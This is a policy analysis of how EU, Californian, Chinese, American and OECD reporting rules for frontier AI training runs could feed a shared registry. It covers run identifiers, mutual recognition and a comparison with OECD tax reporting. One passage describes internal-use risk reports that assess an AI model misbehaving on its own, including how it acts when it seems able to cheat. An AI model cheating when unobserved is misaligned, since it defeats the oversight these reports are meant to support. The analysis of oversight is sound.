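An EU notice and a Californian transparency report on the same model would together fill most of a registry entry. The notice supplies the developer's name and the training compute, while the report supplies the release date and, from large developers, the results of risk assessments. But neither has to give the dates of the training run or a model identifier that would show that both documents describe the same model.

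| | BIS rule (proposed, never in force) | EU notification | California's SB 53 | China's filings | OECD reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Run above 10^26 operations, or a large new cluster | Model above 10^25 FLOP, or expected to be | Release of a model above 10^26 operations; internal-use risk assessment; critical safety incident | Public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | None; organisations volunteer |
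| Unit registered | Training run or cluster | Model, including later versions | Released model or incident | Service or algorithm | Organisation |
| Timing | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will | At or before release; about every three months for internal use; 15 days for incidents | Before launch for chatbots, in practice | Yearly |
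| Recipient | BIS | AI Office | The public, through the developer's website; OES | Provincial and central CAC offices | OECD, which publishes everything |
| Required fields | Planned activities, then answers on four subjects | Compute estimate and method | Release date, languages, outputs and uses; risk summaries from large developers | Provider, service, algorithm type, self-assessment, test material | Answers about company practices |
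| Format | Email, then a questionnaire | Documents sent through EU SEND | Web page or system card; secure website for OES | Forms, documents and test accounts | Online questionnaire |
| Models never released | Covered | Doubtful, unless they share a training run with a marketed model | Only in internal-use summaries, which need not name them | Not covered | Not listed |

The hardest difference to overcome is in what each filing covers. BIS would have recorded training runs, whereas the AI Office records models, the CAC services and the OECD organisations. The CAC's public entry for a chatbot does not identify the training run that produced its model, and several chatbots may use models from the same run.

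### A filing calendar for one model

The company from the SB 53 example trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in California from February 1 to May 20, 2027. It earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's code of practice. In September 2026 it decided to do the training run, and it planned from the start to sell the model in Europe. American customers get access on October 5, 2027, and European customers on November 8.

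| Date | Recipient | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2026 | BIS, under its rule | The company plans a run above 10^26 operations within six months |
| November 21, 2026 | BIS, under its rule | Answers about the planned training, security and any test results, if BIS sent questions on October 22 |
| January 15, 2027 | BIS, under its rule | The run is still planned; any large cluster the company expects to acquire by July 15 |
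| January 24 | AI Office | Estimated compute of 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the method |
| February 1 to May 20 | No new filing without the BIS rule | Training takes place |
| June 30 | OES | A summary of risks from internal use, which need not name the model |
| October 5 | The public | Release date, uses, and summaries of risk assessments |
| By November 8 | AI Office | Full model report under the code of practice |
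| Any time in 2027 | OECD, if the company takes part | The company's general practices, but not this model |

The CAC would learn nothing unless the company offered a service to the public in mainland China.

Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register, BIS would have received its second notice about the run on January 15, 17 days before training began. Without the rule, the first official notice comes 101 days after October 15 and goes to Brussels instead of Washington. The company does not have to tell any federal office about the model, although it may volunteer access shortly before release.

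The AI Office's notice depends on the company's plans for Europe. Suppose the company has none until August, and so files nothing in January. At a steady pace, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP on February 4 and 10^26 on March 9, but no government would receive a filing about it until the summary for OES on June 30. New York's new office should receive a similar summary, because the state's RAISE Act has the same reporting schedule for internal use.

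Companies can keep a model internal for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos in-house from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

### Which laws would have to change

Governments could forward the filings they already receive, add a short common form to each notification system, or agree to accept a single filing. Each option would require new law in at least one jurisdiction.

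| | Forward existing filings | Add a common form | Recognise one filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A decision or new rule to release old survey answers; no current compulsory filings to forward | A new statute, or a revived BIS rule | A new statute that creates a duty and accepts foreign filings |
| EU | Article 78, if an international body receives the files | Article 52, to make dates and an identifier compulsory | Article 52, to accept a filing made elsewhere |
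| California | SB 53's list of recipients | SB 53, to add a filing before training | SB 53, to accept more than federal incident rules |
| China | Official approval to share more than the public list | The CAC's forms, and Article 2 of the 2023 measures for unreleased models | The filing regulations, and approval to exchange data |
| OECD | Nothing | The questionnaire, plus a confidential annex | Nothing, but a voluntary report cannot replace a legal duty |

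The entry for the EU's common form follows from the wording of Article 52, as published by the European Commission. A notice must include the information "necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition. A compute figure is enough to demonstrate this, so the notice doesn't have to include a start date. The Commission could ask for a start date in its guidelines, but a developer could decline to give it.

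### Forwarding what already exists

This option would create no extra work for developers. It also has some support in a set of recommendations on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which urges the AI Office to work more closely with other jurisdictions, using the unique information it receives from developers while respecting trade secrets.

However, the registry would contain little information. Only the EU's files would reliably include compute figures, and no American notice would arrive before training. The confidentiality rules would keep out much of the rest.

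Matching the filings would also be difficult. In the example, the only fact that both the January notice and the October transparency report must contain is the developer's identity. If the company trained three frontier models in 2027, the registry would hold three notices and three reports, which could be paired in six ways. Developers will often volunteer a model's name, but it may be a working title in January and a different product name by October. Staff could usually find the right pairs from news coverage, at least for released models, but outsiders can already compile a rough list of those models without any forwarded files.

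Incident reports raise the same problem even within one jurisdiction. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes that the Commission has published a standard template for serious incidents but no system yet connects the combined reports to the tests developers run.

Forwarding the EU's notices could still be a reasonable first step, because it would give other regulators compute figures they cannot get from public documents. It would not make the other filings more complete.

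### Adding a short common form

Each authority could keep its own paperwork and attach a standard page listing the developer, model, compute, capabilities and dates, so that a computer could sort the registry's entries. Longer safety documents would stay with the authority that collected them, so the registry would lack that detail.

The closest existing work is an April 2026 guide by Delaney and colleagues. They designed one report on the internal use of AI models to satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. The report covers two threats, an AI model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the developer presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity. For a model, this evidence includes its scores on dangerous-capability tests (means), its behaviour when it seems to have a chance to cheat (motive) and its permissions inside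 the company (opportunity). The section on employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because it could show a malicious insider how to avoid detection. The rest is more suitable for a public summary.

Under the guide, a developer would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That makes the guide useful for models the public never sees, but the report would still come after training. The guide's list of key indicators also omits training compute. The guide does suggest that one document can serve both the EU's voluntary code and two state laws with nearly identical wording. A one-page form should be easier to agree on than a full risk report.

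One obstacle, according to CSIS, is that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but disagree on definitions and scope. A common form can avoid some of this disagreement by collecting facts instead of legal conclusions. Developers would report how much compute a training run will use, and each authority would decide whether that makes the model "frontier" or a source of "systemic risk". Countries would still have to count compute the same way.

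The extra paperwork is a weak objection. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and expects each to do one or two a year. Even a dozen developers with two runs each would submit only 24 forms a year.

False answers are a more serious concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments could monitor AI chips, finds that neither the EU nor the US established an independent technical way to check reported compute or to find undisclosed runs. A common form would let authorities compare what a company told each of them, which would expose inconsistent figures but not a false figure that the company gave to all of them.

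### An identifier for each run

The common form works much better if every filing on a model carries the same identifier. Without one, staff would have to match filings by the developer's name, the dates and the compute, and compute figures are too imprecise to match reliably. The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30 percent of it. If a model took 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, one office might receive an honest estimate of 2.4 × 10^26 and another 4.2 × 10^26. If the company ran two large training jobs in the same months, nobody could tell from these numbers whether the filings described one model or two.

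The US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices is a working precedent. As McKernon and colleagues describe it, the database holds unique device identifiers, product names, models and versions so that officials can follow a device throughout its life.

For AI models, the identifier should belong to the main pre-training run, because the Commission already treats everything a developer builds from such a run as one model. The developer could create the identifier before training by combining its company registration number with a random code. A sequential number would be simpler, but a rival who saw the number 7 on a released model could infer that the company had registered six earlier runs.

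In the example, the company would put the code on its January notice to the AI Office and repeat it in the June summary for OES, the October transparency report and the November model report. The registry would then have one entry with four documents attached, and they would stay linked even if product names changed.

Developers could already create such codes voluntarily. But a company that wanted to obscure its record could give the same run two codes, so the laws would have to require a single code for each run and penalise false ones.

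### One filing that every authority accepts

Under mutual recognition, a developer would file with one authority, normally in its home country, and the other authorities would accept that filing as meeting their own notification requirements. SB 53 has a limited version of this in its clause on federal incident rules, but a general system would also need recognition between countries.

Duplicates would largely disappear, since each run would produce one filing. Two subsidiaries could still both file if each believed it had to, so the laws would need a rule that the parent company files for the whole group. Later reports on incidents or releases would still need the identifier to link them to the original entry.

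If the AI Office accepted an American filing in place of its own notice, the main thing it would lose is direct access to the developer, since it might have to send any questions through the US government. Governments are unlikely to give up all their own reporting requirements. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors expect many of them to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Recognition could therefore cover only the initial notice, and each authority could keep its right to ask questions and receive warnings.

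A deeper problem is that every authority would depend on the home country's law. If other governments had relied on American filings in 2024, President Trump's revocation of the filing requirement would have ended their records too. A backup rule, like the one tax authorities already have, would fix this by letting other countries demand the filing if the home country stops requiring it.

### How governments built country-by-country tax reporting

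Large multinational companies report their revenue, profits, taxes and employees for each country in which they operate. Each company files one report on a common form, usually with the tax authority where its parent company is based, and that authority automatically sends it to the other tax authorities concerned.

Country-by-country reporting began as part of a project against base erosion and profit shifting, in which companies move profits to low-tax places. Leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, called for better reporting in 2013. The OECD published the design in 2015, and tax authorities exchanged the first reports in June 2018.

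According to the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*, the design came with several parts that governments could adopt:

- a template for the report
- a model law that requires parent companies to file, with backup rules for when the home country does not
- three model agreements for exchanging reports, each based on a different kind of existing tax treaty

The OECD also wrote a standard electronic format for the reports and a second format for error messages, which a tax authority can use to tell the sender of a faulty report what to correct. To receive reports, a country must have a system to ensure its officials use them appropriately. Countries that have signed the multilateral agreement exchange reports under it only after listing each other as partners.

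That last feature would suit an AI registry because a government could join the common system without agreeing to send its filings to every rival. The United States, for example, takes part in the exchange of tax reports through more than 41 bilateral agreements instead of a single multilateral one.

### The record on participation and data quality

Participation grew steadily. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026) show that 49 jurisdictions had compulsory filing for 2016 and another nine accepted voluntary reports. By 2023, 109 of the 146 members of the tax project had compulsory filing. The threshold is €750 million in annual revenue. The rules cover almost every group above it, according to the OECD's annual review of members' laws, *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025).

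Countries were slower to agree to exchange country-by-country tax reports than to require companies to file them. The accounting firm EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025) reports that more than 120 jurisdictions had filing rules, while 101 had agreements to exchange the reports. By May 2026, 115 had signed the multilateral exchange agreement, according to the tax news service RegFollower.

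The United States and China both supply combined statistics to the OECD. For 2023, these covered 2,098 groups with American parents and 836 with Chinese ones. This shows that both countries can run the same filing system, though not that they exchange individual reports with each other.

For 2023, companies also filed 342 reports under the backup rules, in a country other than their parent's home. This arrangement is meant for cases where the home country may lack rules of its own.

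The data took longer to improve. Some companies counted dividends from their own subsidiaries as profit, which counted the same money twice. The OECD told them to stop in November 2019, but its *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2025) still warned that better figures would take several years, because countries had to revise their instructions and companies then had to follow them. Differences in accounting rules also make reports hard to compare. In May 2025 the OECD published a list of common mistakes, including badly formatted data and the wrong jurisdiction, according to *OECD highlights common errors in Country-by-Country Reports* (2025), a summary by the tax advisory firm Rödl & Partner.

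An AI form with five fields leaves less room for such errors. But companies can calculate training compute, like profit, in several defensible ways. If governments changed the counting rules after the registry opened, older and newer entries might not be comparable for years.

The choice of one main recipient has been controversial from the start. Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country-by-country reporting as required by the G8* (2015) objected that only one tax authority could question a company about its report, while the rest would have to use slow treaty procedures. The delay could matter more for AI, because a question about a training run loses much of its value once the run has finished.

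### Where the tax comparison fails

A group usually files its tax report one year after its financial year ends, when the figures are of little use to its competitors. A registry of training runs would need information before the runs begin, when it is most sensitive.

Tax authorities also started with more than AI regulators have now. They had taxpayer numbers for matching companies, auditors who could inspect accounts, and treaties under which they already exchanged information. They could expect to recover money by using the information they received. AI regulators have no shared model numbers and few ways to check a compute figure, and many countries have no AI regulator.

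The slow start would be a bigger problem for AI. Nearly three years passed between the OECD's design and the first exchanges. If training compute doubles about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, the largest runs would grow about fortyfold in that time. The €750 million threshold could remain useful over that period, but a compute threshold would need regular review.

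A country's absence would also weaken a frontier registry more than it would weaken the tax reporting system. American groups make up a little over a fifth of those in the 2023 tax statistics, so that system would still be useful without them. A frontier registry without American developers would miss most of the models it was meant to record, and China's absence would leave another large gap.

However, the tax system solves one problem that the AI filings do not, because a group's tax report covers its activities everywhere, not only in the countries that receive the report. An AI law could likewise require any developer that sells a frontier model in Europe to list all its runs above 10^25 FLOP, including those for models it keeps in-house. If the company in the example already had an earlier frontier model on the European market, it could then not avoid the January notice by deciding later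 where to sell the new one.

This would require an amendment to the AI Act, and the US government would probably object to the EU collecting information on American research models. The EU could reply that the list does not regulate those models, and that the company could report in the US instead if Congress created a duty to file there. A developer that sold nothing in Europe would still be outside the system.
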